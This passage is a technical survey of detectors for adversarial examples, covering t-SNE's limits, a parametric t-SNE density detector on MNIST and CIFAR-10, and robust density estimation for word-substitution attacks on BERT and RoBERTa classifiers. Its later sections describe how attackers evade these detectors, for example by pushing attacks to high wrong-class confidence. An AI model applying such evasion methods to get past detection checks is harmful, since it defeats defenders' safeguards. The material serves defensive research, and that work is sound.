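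This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc in the plane multiplies its area by only four. Points at a moderate distance in ten dimensions therefore don't all fit at a moderate distance in the plane. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian in the map too, and these points crowded together in the middle. The heavy tail lets them spread out. A pair whose similarity should be a hundredth of that of two coinciding points has to be 2.1 units apart under a Gaussian curve $e^{-d^2}$, but 9.9 units apart under the t-distribution. For a pair at half the maximum similarity, the distances are much closer, at 0.83 and 1.

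Gradient descent places the map points so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

The t-SNE objective penalises placing neighbours far apart much more than placing distant points close together. A pair that is close in the original space but far apart in the map, say with $p_{ij}=0.01$ and $q_{ij}=0.001$, adds 0.023. If the two values are swapped, the pair's own term is slightly negative, and the only penalty is that its large $q_{ij}$ leaves less probability for other pairs.

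The gradient for one map point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1},$$

which acts like a set of springs. Each one pulls a pair together if the map shows it as too dissimilar and pushes it apart if the map shows it as too similar. The descent starts from random positions and the cost has many local minima, so two runs on the same data can give different maps.

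On 6,000 MNIST digits, t-SNE separated the ten classes almost perfectly without using any labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton also tried a variant that used all 60,000 digits to compute the similarities. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13% on this variant's two-dimensional map and 5.75% on the original 784 pixels. The map may still lose what distinguishes an adversarial example from a normal one, because t-SNE is not designed to preserve a difference that hardly affects which points are neighbours.

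### Placing a new point

t-SNE produces a list of coordinates, one pair for each training point, and no rule for getting from $x$ to $y$. To find out where a new input belongs, one has to add it to the data and run the whole optimisation again. The old points then move too, so a density fitted on the previous map no longer applies. In its 2008 form the method was also impractical beyond about 10,000 points, because it compares every point with every other. A detector has to score each input as it arrives, and it can't redraw the map every time.

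Parametric t-SNE removes this obstacle. In van der Maaten (2009), in *Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure*, a neural network $f_W$ with weights $W$ computes the map position, $y_i = f_W(x_i)$. Training minimises the same cost $C$, but over the weights instead of the coordinates:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W} = \sum_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{\partial f_W(x_i)}{\partial W} .$$

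After training, the network places a new input in one pass, without moving the existing points. The 2019 detector paper cites this work for t-SNE, so the detector presumably uses the parametric version, although the paper does not describe a mapping network.

A trained network places new points less accurately than the points it learned from. Crecchi and a partly different group of co-authors measured this a year later (Crecchi, de Bodt and colleagues (2020), in *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE*). They held out 30% of each of four small data sets, trained the mapping network on the rest, and then mapped everything. Their measure starts from $Q(K)$, the average share of a point's $K$ nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its $K$ nearest in the map. A random map would score about $K/(N-1)$ with $N$ points, so they rescaled it:

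$$R(K) = \frac{(N-1)\,Q(K) - K}{N-1-K},$$

which is 0 on average for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. With 1,001 points and $K=10$, a map that keeps half of each point's neighbours scores 0.49.

After the new points were added, every version they tried preserved large neighbourhoods better than small ones. They suspected this was because the training sets were small, with about 1,000 points or fewer. They also found that a poorly chosen perplexity severely damaged the map, so they averaged the similarities over perplexities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. This did about as well as the best single perplexity and required no tuning.

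A kernel density estimate is a local measurement, so small errors in where the network places a new input directly affect its score. The detector can flag an ordinary digit placed slightly outside its class's cluster and miss an adversarial one placed slightly inside. The choice of perplexity also matters for the detector, but the 2019 paper does not give the value.

### What the map does not preserve

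Dense regions in a t-SNE plot don't reliably hold typical points, and gaps don't reliably show distance, although people often read the plot as if it were an ordinary scatter plot.

t-SNE tends to lose differences in density. The binary search gives every point the same effective number of neighbours, so the Gaussians are narrow where data are dense and wide where they are sparse. If one of two distant clusters is an exact copy of the other with all distances ten times larger, every width $\sigma_i$ in it is also ten times larger. The similarities inside the two clusters are then identical and give t-SNE no basis for drawing one more spread out than the other. Within one class of images, a tight core of typical digits and a loose fringe of odd ones will therefore tend to look more alike in density on the map than they really are, and a density detector depends on that difference.

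Distances between clusters are just as unreliable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, base their main results on one property of the formula for $p_{j|i}$. Add the same constant $c$ to every squared distance in the data. Each exponential gains the same factor,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2+c}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

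which appears above and below the fraction line and cancels. The similarities do not change, and neither do the maps. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns these into 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters were three times as far apart as their members, and are now only 4% further apart, yet t-SNE draws the same picture.

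Their theorem expresses this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with that to the nearest other cluster, and runs from −1 to 1. For any data set and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another data set that has exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score $\epsilon$ times as large. Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real set of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbour as before. A gap on the map is therefore some evidence about which points are closest to each other, but hardly any about how far apart the groups are.

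t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Earlier theory had guaranteed that it would show clusters that are round and well separated, but Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found many data sets with clear clusters that it failed to show, and they dispute the guarantees as well. The maps can be unstable too. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the map no longer showed the two clusters. In so many dimensions the original points are all nearly equally far from one another, so the added point in the middle became the nearest neighbour of most of them.

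For a detector, the most relevant result is that t-SNE limits how extreme an outlier can look on the map. Bergam and colleagues measure extremeness as the width of the empty gap between the outlier and the rest of the data, divided by the diameter of the rest. They prove that in a finished t-SNE map this ratio can't be much above 3.3, however extreme the outlier was in the original data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. This happens because every point has a total similarity of at least $1/2n$ to the others. However far away a point is, t-SNE widens its Gaussian until it has its full quota of neighbours. Similarities on the map fall with distance, so t-SNE can match that total only by placing the point near the others.

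They tried t-SNE on credit-card transactions, with 50 frauds among 5,050 points. It mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while principal component analysis, a linear method, kept most of the frauds separate. They concluded that t-SNE is the wrong tool for outlier detection.

That verdict only partly applies to the 2019 detector, because the theorem covers only points used to make the map. The network in parametric t-SNE can place a new input anywhere, including far from all the training points, but there is no guarantee that it will. Training doesn't teach it to place strange inputs in empty parts of the map unless someone supplies such inputs.

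A density fitted on the map therefore measures how often the mapping network sends natural images of a class to a given spot. It only loosely estimates the density of the features themselves. It can still help detect adversarial inputs if the network sends them somewhere else, which has to be shown by experiment.

### How the detector works

Crecchi and colleagues start from a classifier that someone has already trained, and leave it unchanged. To potentially every layer they attach what they call a layer detector. It has two parts for each class, a mapper and a density estimator. An input $x$ goes through these steps:

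1. The classifier processes $x$, and the detector records the activations $h_l(x)$ at each monitored layer $l$.
2. At each layer, the mapper $g_{l,c}$ for each class $c$ sends $h_l(x)$ to a point in two or three dimensions.
3. The estimator for that layer and class gives the density at that point. It is a KDE, which Crecchi and colleagues fit on natural images of class $c$ only.
4. A combiner reads the scores from all classes at all layers and decides whether $x$ is adversarial. If it decides so, the detector overrides the classifier's answer with class $N+1$, where $N$ is the number of real classes.

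Crecchi and colleagues give no formula for the score in step 3. With the Gaussian kernel of the Feinman detector it would be

$$s_{l,c}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i\in X_c}\exp\left(-\frac{\|g_{l,c}(h_l(x)) - g_{l,c}(h_l(x_i))\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_c$ is the set of natural training images of class $c$. They treat the scores as probabilities, so some rescaling must follow, but they don't describe it.

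Besides the compression, the main difference from the Feinman detector is that this one scores every class at every monitored layer, not just the predicted class at the last hidden layer. With ten classes and four monitored layers, as in the architecture they draw, it has 40 mappers and 40 densities, and computes 40 scores for each input.

The detector has a combiner because of how the scores change from layer to layer. Crecchi and colleagues plot them for one MNIST digit and for an adversarial copy of it. For the natural digit, the score of the true class stays above 0.5 at every layer. For the copy, that score falls to just above zero and is hard to distinguish from the scores of the other nine classes. The true class is unknown at run time, so the combiner has to check whether any class's score stays high throughout. The plots show a single pair of images, chosen for illustration, so they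 don't show how often an adversarial input gets consistently high scores for the wrong class, which would make it look normal.

The combiner is a support vector machine, a detail given not in the 2019 paper but in *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same group that describes many detectors within one general scheme. *FADER* also counts the t-SNE detector among those that compare each input with a large and uncontrolled number of stored examples. If the detector stored all 60,000 MNIST training images at four layers, each input would need 240,000 kernel evaluations. The number of mappers also grows with the number of classes, so 1,000 classes at four layers would require 4,000 mappers.

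### The separability test

Before building the detector, Crecchi and colleagues tested on MNIST whether t-SNE separates natural from adversarial activations. A map learned only from natural images did not separate them from adversarial images added afterwards, but a map learned from a mixture of the two placed them in clearly separate clusters.

The failure is the more informative result. If attacks push features off the data manifold, a density estimate built only from natural data should detect them. But when the map was built only from natural data, adversarial images landed among the natural ones, so a KDE fitted on that map would have accepted them.

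There are at least two possible explanations for why a mapper trained only on natural activations fails to separate adversarial ones. Adversarial activations might lie so close to natural ones that no method trained on natural data could separate them. Or they might differ in directions that natural activations hardly use, and the mapper flattened those directions because it was not trained to distinguish anything along them. The second seems more likely, because the mixed map did show a difference. t-SNE doesn't use labels, so if it put adversarial images in a cluster of their own, their nearest neighbours in the network's activations must mostly have been other adversarial images.

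The mixed map is weaker evidence than it looks. Because of the shift property above, clusters can be far apart on the map even when they are very close together in the activations. The comparison between the two maps may also be uneven. The adversarial images were necessarily new to the natural-only map, and parametric t-SNE places new points badly. Crecchi and colleagues don't say whether the adversarial images on the mixed map were also new to it or were the ones it had learned from. If it had learned from them, part of the improvement would come from that alone.

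Crecchi and colleagues therefore trained every mapper on both natural and adversarial images. This makes the method partly supervised, because the density estimators are fitted only to natural data but work on a map shaped by the adversarial examples that the defender supplied. *FADER* accordingly lists the t-SNE detector as one of three, out of eight, that need adversarial examples for training. The density detector of Feinman and colleagues is not among the three, although its logistic regression used adversarial examples to weight its two scores. The t-SNE detector depends on them more, because without them its map does not separate natural from adversarial images.

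Crecchi and colleagues compare training their detector with adversarial training, where the constant need for new examples pushes people towards fast, weak attacks such as FGSM. With the detector, the classifier never changes, so one batch of adversarial examples, made before training, is enough for all the mappers at all the layers. The defender therefore has time for a slow, strong attack, and Crecchi and colleagues used C&W.

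Their argument for using a single attack also comes from adversarial training, which is that if the training attack is general enough, protection against it should cover weaker ones. They report that mappers trained on C&W examples also separated those from FGSM, BIM and PGD. This matters because a detector that recognised only its training attack would be of little use. But the three test attacks all follow the gradient of the same kind of loss, and BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack. An attack that sends activations somewhere C&W does not would give the mapper inputs unlike any it had seen, and the map trained only on natural examples failed on such inputs.

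It also doesn't show what the density estimate contributes. If natural and adversarial images already form separate clusters, an ordinary classifier trained on the same C&W examples might tell them apart equally well, without a map or density estimate. Comparing the two methods would have settled the question. Metzen and colleagues had built such classifiers two years earlier, and Crecchi and colleagues took from them the idea of attaching detectors to inner layers.

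### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The classifier was a small convolutional network of the LeNet type, a design from the 1990s for reading digits. Crecchi and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, BIM and PGD, measuring the changes in L2 distance, and plotted security evaluation curves for the classifier alone and for the classifier with the detector. They report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Classifier, clean images | Classifier, under attack | With the detector, under attack |
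|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | falls to near 0 | above 0.8 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | falls to near 0 | above 0.7 on average |

This is a large improvement against attackers who ignore the detector, because an image that would have fooled the classifier now usually ends up in the extra class.

The detector's own performance is harder to judge, because the accuracy in the last column combines correct acceptances and correct rejections. The detector should accept an image and let the classifier label it when the perturbation is too small to change the prediction, and reject it when the prediction has changed. An accuracy of 0.8 could come from a detector that misses a fifth of the successful attacks, one that catches them all but rejects many harmless images, or something in between. A detector that rejected everything would score close to 1 at large budgets, where nearly every prediction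 has changed, and 0 on clean images.

On CIFAR-10 the classifier gets 23% of clean images wrong, and a detector can't raise the accuracy on clean images because rejecting a natural image always counts as an error. If the detector wrongly rejected 10% of the images that the classifier gets right, the accuracy without any attack would be $0.77 \times 0.9 \approx 0.69$. An average above 0.7 under attack therefore probably includes larger budgets at which most of the system's correct answers are rejections, along with small budgets at which the system can't do much better than 0.77.

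The CIFAR-10 classifier is also weak for its time. It is a LeNet-type network with 77% accuracy, while the ResNet on which Carlini and Wagner saw density estimation fail without compression had 91.5%. The obvious question about a detector like this one is whether compression repairs that failure, and a test on the weaker network tells us little about it.

### What the paper leaves open

Crecchi and colleagues presented the detector at ESANN, a European symposium on neural networks, and called the results preliminary. For a reader who wants to know how well it works, the gaps are considerable:

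- They give no false-positive rate, no detection rate and no AUC, so one can't set the detector beside the ones in the previous section or work out how many of its alarms would be false.
- They compare it with no other detector. The most useful comparison would be a KDE on the same layers without t-SNE, because that would isolate the effect of compression.
- Unlike Feinman and colleagues, they include no images with random noise of the same size as the attack.
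- They omit most of the settings that someone would need to rebuild it: the perplexity, the bandwidth, the design of the mapping network and the data on which they trained the combiner. It is also unclear whether the mapper for a class learned from adversarial images that started in that class or from those that ended up there. The two can lie in quite different places.
- They report no repeated runs, although t-SNE maps can vary from run to run.
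- They test no adaptive attack.

The last gap is the most serious, and Crecchi and colleagues were open about it. They describe their attackers as non-adaptive in the abstract, and in the closing paragraph they leave for later a comparison with existing detectors and a test on "adaptive attacks that also try to bypass the detection method". In the introduction, they cite *Wild Patterns* and name detection and rejection as one of two groups of defences that remain effective against adaptive attackers. They expected this of their own detector but had not tested it.

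Crecchi's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Safety under Non-Stationarity Assumptions* (2021), returned to the t-SNE detector as one case within a general detection framework. The experiments in *FADER* included an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, but the group ran it on two detectors built from support vector machines and on faster versions of them, not on the t-SNE detector.

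## Kernel PCA and robust density estimation for text

The t-SNE detector needed adversarial examples to build its map. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduces robust density estimation (RDE), a detector for attacks that swap words in a text. Like the t-SNE detector, RDE compresses features non-linearly and then estimates a density, but it is fitted on normal data alone.

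### Attacks that swap words

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text classifiers search for word substitutions. A typical attack deletes each word in turn to find which matter most to the prediction, then replaces those words with near-synonyms until the predicted class changes. This takes many queries to the classifier but no gradients.

Text attacks also have no perturbation budget in the L2 or L∞ sense. The altered text has to pass a set of checks instead, usually on grammar and on similarity of meaning. Yoo and colleagues used four attacks:

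- **TextFooler** picks replacements with similar word vectors. A sentence encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors, must score the new text at 0.84 or more for similarity to the original.
- **TF-adjusted** is a stricter TextFooler that requires a similarity of 0.98.
- **PWWS** takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.
- **BAE** uses the language model BERT to propose replacements that fit the context.

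Stricter checks make an attack much less successful. Against a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 99% of the time, PWWS 97%, BAE 64%, and TF-adjusted, which has stricter checks, 11%. All four stop as soon as the prediction changes, so they tend to leave their examples close to the decision boundary, which mattered a great deal for the detector.

### Why a plain Gaussian breaks down

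BERT and RoBERTa, language models that researchers often adapt for classification, turn each text into a feature vector of 768 numbers just before the classification layer. The simplest density model fits one Gaussian per class to these vectors and scores a text by its Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class.

The difficulty comes from the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. For BERT and RoBERTa, the smallest eigenvalues were around $10^{-12}$. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation from the mean along each direction by the variance in that direction. If the estimated mean is wrong by 0.001 along a direction with variance $10^{-12}$, that error alone adds $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-12} = 10^6$ to the squared distance, while a typical normal point in 768 dimensions has a squared distance of about 768.

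Errors of that size are realistic. When Yoo and colleagues estimated the mean of a known 768-dimensional Gaussian from 16,384 samples, the relative error was still around 0.001. They show that the sensitivity of the distance to such errors is at most a constant divided by the smallest eigenvalue, so in the worst case an error of this size could grow by a factor of $10^9$. More data would help only partly, because IMDB already has 12,500 training reviews per class, far more than the 768 dimensions, and they suspect that the tiny eigenvalues come from redundant features.

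How much this hurts detection depends on the model. Against TextFooler on Yelp restaurant reviews, the plain Gaussian had an AUC of 0.963 with RoBERTa but only 0.665 with BERT.

### Kernel PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, keeps the first few and drops the rest. Dropping the directions with tiny variance removes the cause of the problem above. Ordinary PCA finds only straight directions. Kernel PCA, which Schölkopf, Smola and Müller published in 1998, first maps each point $z$ to $\phi(z)$ in a much higher-dimensional space and then runs PCA there. A curved pattern in the original data can become a straight one in that space.

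Nobody has to compute $\phi(z)$, because PCA can work from inner products alone, and a kernel function supplies those. Yoo and colleagues use the radial basis kernel, which is the same Gaussian bump as in a kernel density estimate:

$$k(z,z') = \phi(z)^{\top}\phi(z') = \exp(-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2).$$

The method then has four steps:

1. **Kernel matrix.** For $N$ training points, compute the $N \times N$ matrix $K$ with entries $K_{ij} = k(z_i,z_j)$.
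2. **Centring.** PCA assumes that the data have mean zero. The mean of the $\phi(z_i)$ is out of reach, but its effect on the inner products is easy to remove. With $J$ the $N\times N$ matrix whose entries are all $1/N$,

$$\tilde K = K - JK - KJ + JKJ .$$

3. **Eigenvectors.** Every principal direction with non-zero variance is a weighted sum of the centred training points, $v = \sum_i a_i \tilde\phi(z_i)$. Putting this into the eigenvalue equation of PCA gives $\tilde K a = \mu a$. Keep the $P$ eigenvectors with the largest $\mu$, and scale each so that $\mu\, a^{\top}a = 1$, which makes $v$ one unit long.
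4. **Projection.** The $m$-th coordinate of a new point $z$ is

$$y_m(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^{(m)}\, \tilde k(z,z_i),$$

where $\tilde k$ is the kernel after centring with the averages from the training points.

Step 4 places a new point without moving the old ones, which t-SNE can do only in its parametric version. Kernel PCA also has no random start, so the same data always give the same map, apart from the sign of each axis.

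The main computational burden is the kernel matrix. Yoo and colleagues sampled 8,000 training texts to fit it in memory, which gives 64 million entries, or about half a gigabyte. A matrix for all 120,000 training texts of AG-News, a set of news items in four topics, would need about 115 gigabytes. With the 8,000-text sample, each new text requires 8,000 kernel evaluations.

A tiny case shows what the radial basis kernel does to outliers. Take a single feature, two training points at 0 and 3, and $\gamma = 1$. The kernel between the two points is $e^{-9}$, practically zero, and the one principal coordinate is very nearly

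$$y(z) = \frac{k(z,0) - k(z,3)}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The training points land at 0.71 and −0.71, and an input at 0.5 lands at 0.55. Inputs at 10 and 1,000 both land at 0, because both kernel values are practically zero. With any number of training points, every input far from all of them, relative to the kernel width, projects to the same spot. Kernel PCA therefore limits how extreme an outlier can look, much as t-SNE does. The detector can still reject distant inputs if that spot lies outside the cloud of every class, as it does here if the clouds around 0.71 and −0.71 are tight.

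Yoo and colleagues kept $P = 100$ dimensions in every experiment and found that the results changed little across a wide range of $P$. Keeping only the leading components can discard useful evidence, as it would have in the CLIP tests of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a score based on the discarded part, the reconstruction error, which measures how badly the kept components reproduce an input. The paper used it to detect inputs unlike the training data, with no attacker. Linear PCA failed on last-layer features, while kernel PCA worked with a cosine kernel, either alone or followed by a Gaussian kernel. The choice of kernel probably matters for adversarial examples too, but RDE has used only one.

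### Minimum Covariance Determinant

Kernel PCA removes troublesome directions from the features but does not remove outliers from the training data. When Yoo and colleagues plotted the compressed features of BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, a few training texts sat in the wrong class's cluster and many others lay well outside their own. Such points pull the mean towards them and stretch the covariance, so the fitted Gaussian accepts inputs that it should reject.

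The Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, ignores outliers. It looks for the $h$ of a class's $N$ points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and takes the mean and covariance from those points. The determinant grows with the volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance describes, so the method in effect finds the most tightly packed $h$ points.

Suppose a class has five points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. In one dimension the determinant is just the variance. All five together have mean 6 and variance 50. With $h = 4$, the best subset is 1, 2, 3 and 4, with mean 2.5 and variance 1.25. A new input at 10 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $4^2/50 = 0.32$ under the first estimate, which looks perfectly ordinary, and $7.5^2/1.25 = 45$ under the second. (In practice, software also rescales the covariance upward, since a tight subset understates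 the true spread.)

Trying every subset is impossible for thousands of points. The usual algorithm starts from a guess, computes the mean and covariance, keeps the $h$ points with the smallest Mahalanobis distances, and repeats until the subset stops changing. The determinant never increases between rounds, but the search can stop at a subset that isn't the best. Yoo and colleagues used the default $h = (N+P+1)/2$. With 4,000 texts in a class and 100 dimensions, $h$ is 2,050, so the estimate uses about half the data.

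Compressing first also helps because the method needs fewer variables than $h$, as *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) points out. Otherwise the determinant is zero for every subset and there is nothing to minimise.

With $\hat\mu_c$ and $\hat\Sigma_c$ from MCD for each class, the score of a text is its log-likelihood under the predicted class $c$:

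$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\,(y-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(y-\hat\mu_c) - \tfrac12\log\det\hat\Sigma_c + \text{const},$$

where $y$ is the 100-dimensional projection. RDE rejects texts that score below a threshold. The defender can set the threshold by deciding what share of normal texts to lose, so neither the fit nor the threshold requires an adversarial example. Estimating the parameters took about 25 seconds.

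### Results on the benchmark

Some text attacks are very slow. TF-adjusted needed up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples on IMDB. Yoo and colleagues therefore generated the attacks once and released them as a benchmark covering four data sets and four classifiers. The data sets contain long reviews (IMDB and Yelp), news (AG-News) and short sentences (SST-2). They tested RDE on the two strongest classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. TF-adjusted produced too few successful attacks on SST-2 to use, which leaves 30 combinations of data set, attack and model.

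They compared RDE with a plain Gaussian and two detectors that don't use the classifier's features. One, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and measures how much the prediction changes. The other uses perplexity, which is higher when the language model GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS scored 0.867 and RDE scored 0.866.

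The ablation on IMDB separates the contributions of the parts. These are the AUCs with BERT:

| Attack | Plain Gaussian | Linear PCA | Kernel PCA | Kernel PCA and MCD (full RDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| PWWS | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| BAE | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.969 |
| TF-adjusted | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.987 |

Each part helps, and with BERT the step from linear to kernel PCA helps most. The gains look small in AUC but larger in missed attacks. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the plain Gaussian missed about 14% of the TextFooler examples, linear PCA 11% and kernel PCA under 4%. Crecchi and colleagues left out this kind of comparison for t-SNE. The results are decent evidence that non-linear compression is worth using, at least on one data set and against attackers who ignore the detector.

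MCD slightly lowered the AUC in four of the eight AG-News combinations. The plain Gaussian was a simplified version of the detector of Lee and colleagues. It used a separate covariance matrix for each class and did not combine several layers as the original does. The comparison therefore shows what RDE adds to a basic density estimate, but it doesn't test RDE against their full method.

Results on the short sentences of SST-2 were much worse (again with BERT, and a false-positive rate of 10%):

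| Data set | Median length in words | TextFooler: AUC | TextFooler: caught | BAE: AUC | BAE: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 161 | 0.977 | 96.6% | 0.969 | 93.8% |
| Yelp | 152 | 0.964 | 97.9% | 0.962 | 97.1% |
| AG-News | 44 | 0.969 | 95.8% | 0.969 | 96.6% |
| SST-2 | 16 | 0.877 | 66.1% | 0.810 | 48.0% |

Yoo and colleagues suggest sentence length as the reason. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found another reason when they asked people to label attacked SST-2 sentences. Among the BAE examples that their detector missed, people thought the sentiment had changed in 60%. In one, "bright sheen" had become "bad sheen". The classifier is right to change its answer on such a sentence, so the sentence isn't an adversarial example, and its features belong with those of the new class. Some of the apparent failures on SST-2 are therefore faults of the attack, since one substitution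 can easily reverse the meaning of a 16-word sentence.

The benchmark is also easier than real use, because it has roughly equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts and leaves out failed attacks. On IMDB, matching the proportions to the attack's real success rate gave about nine normal reviews for each TF-adjusted one, and the F1 score fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. F1 balances the share of attacks caught against the share of alarms that are correct.

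### Attackers who push past the boundary

Yoo and colleagues did test attackers who know something about the defence. Their first attacker knows that RDE relies on the classifier's features but has no access to the parameters. Instead of stopping when the prediction changes, this attacker keeps replacing words until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability above 90%. The idea is that a text deep inside the wrong class should have features like those of real members of that class. To recover, the defender can fine-tune the classifier on 80 ordinary adversarial examples from earlier attacks. Five small training steps push their predictions towards maximum uncertainty, which moves their features away from the class clusters. The AUCs on IMDB were:

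| Classifier and attack | Attack stops at the boundary | Attack continues to 90% | Same attack, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TextFooler | 0.977 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| BERT, PWWS | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| RoBERTa, TextFooler | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.945 |
| RoBERTa, PWWS | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.945 |

The stronger attack lowers RDE's performance by about 0.03 with BERT and by 0.05 or slightly more with RoBERTa. Fine-tuning recovers between 28% and 64% of that loss without reducing RoBERTa's accuracy on normal reviews. But the detector then needs adversarial examples, which it didn't before, and nothing in the description suggests that the attacker got to respond to the fine-tuned model, as a real attacker would.

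These losses look mild, mostly because AUC hides them. Yin and colleagues ran nearly the same test, continuing the attack to 90% confidence on three data sets, and reported how many examples RDE caught at a false-positive rate of 10%. With BERT and TextFooler:

| Data set | Caught, ordinary attack | Caught, attack continued | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, attack continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 96.0% | 71.9% | 0.970 | 0.925 |
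| SST-2 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| Yelp | 72.0% | 31.5% | 0.896 | 0.827 |

On AG-News, an AUC loss of 0.045 corresponds to a rise in the miss rate from 4% to 28%. The Yelp results should be read with some caution, because RDE started much lower there than in the original benchmark, where it caught 97.9% of attacks. Yin and colleagues describe these results as worse than random guessing, which overstates the case. They compare F1 scores with 50%, but a detector that flags a random tenth of all texts would catch 10% of the attacks and have an F1 score of about 17%. RDE still performs better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

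Their explanation is that detectors had been relying on a shortcut. Ordinary attacks stop at the boundary, so the classifier is unusually unsure about the examples they produce. On all four of their data sets, a detector that used only the classifier's highest probability had a better AUC than RDE against ordinary TextFooler. If they are right, some of what the density estimate picked up in the benchmark was low confidence, which the classifier's output already shows.

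Yoo and colleagues' second attacker has full access, and they accept that it could easily evade RDE by attacking its likelihood score directly. They didn't run that attack, but approximated it with adversarial texts that pushed the classifier to 99% confidence in the wrong class. These texts did evade RDE, but they had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the original, so a human reader or a different kind of detector might catch them.

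That is limited reassurance, because the measures were automatic and the damage to the text came from requiring extreme confidence, which evasion may not need. At 90% confidence, Yin and colleagues found almost no loss of quality. People rated preservation of meaning at 4.08 out of 5 on Yelp, against 4.11 for ordinary attacks, and at 3.90 against 3.96 on SST-2. An attacker with access to the likelihood could also choose synonyms that raise it, and might evade RDE with fewer changes than either test made.

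Both tests are adaptive in the broad sense, but neither attack uses the detector's score, so they give a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. Continuing an attack to evade detection also has a drawback for the attacker, since it changes more words. In the 90% test, the AUCs of FGWS and perplexity rose slightly, and FGWS overtook RDE against PWWS on RoBERTa, 0.953 to 0.920.

### What later text detectors added

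Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, widened the benchmark to nine attacks and replaced the Gaussian with a score called halfspace-mass depth. It cuts the feature space with thousands of random planes and averages the share of training points on the same side as the input, so a point at the edge of the data scores low. With BERT features it had an average AUC of 0.920, against 0.888 for a Mahalanobis score. They present the Mahalanobis score as the method of Yoo and colleagues, but it uses the ordinary mean and covariance, without kernel PCA or MCD, so their comparison doesn't show whether the new score beats RDE. Even with an AUC of 0.92, the false-positive rate was 32% when the detector had to catch 90% of attacks. They argue that the score is safer because attackers can't differentiate it, but this gives little protection against word-swapping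 attacks that don't use gradients.

Other groups built detectors that don't use feature density. Yin and colleagues combined two kinds of uncertainty, one measured by running the classifier with dropout on and the other by hiding random words in the input. When TextFooler continued until the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label, their detector caught 97.5% of adversarial examples on AG-News and 62.0% on SST-2, where RDE caught about half as many. However, this attack targets the classifier's confidence and does not try to evade either uncertainty measure.

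Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, kept the idea of a data manifold but dropped density estimation. Their detector masks words one at a time, fills each gap with a language model, and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. Predictions for normal texts rarely change. They also note that TextFooler examples are easy to detect because they stay close to the decision boundary. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) argues that an adaptive attacker against the first version of this method would have to find texts that fool the classifier and also keep their class when the words are refilled, which could make attacks much harder or even impossible. How far that holds depends on how well the language model fits normal text.

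The newest comparison on the original benchmark is in *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method uses a model already trained to spot replaced words, masks the five most suspicious words and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. On the BERT classifiers for IMDB, AG-News and Yelp, its AUCs ranged from 0.965 to 0.989, against 0.944 to 0.980 for RDE, and it didn't need access to the classifier's features. The comparison leaves out SST-2, where RDE did worst. The assumed attacker can query the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists.

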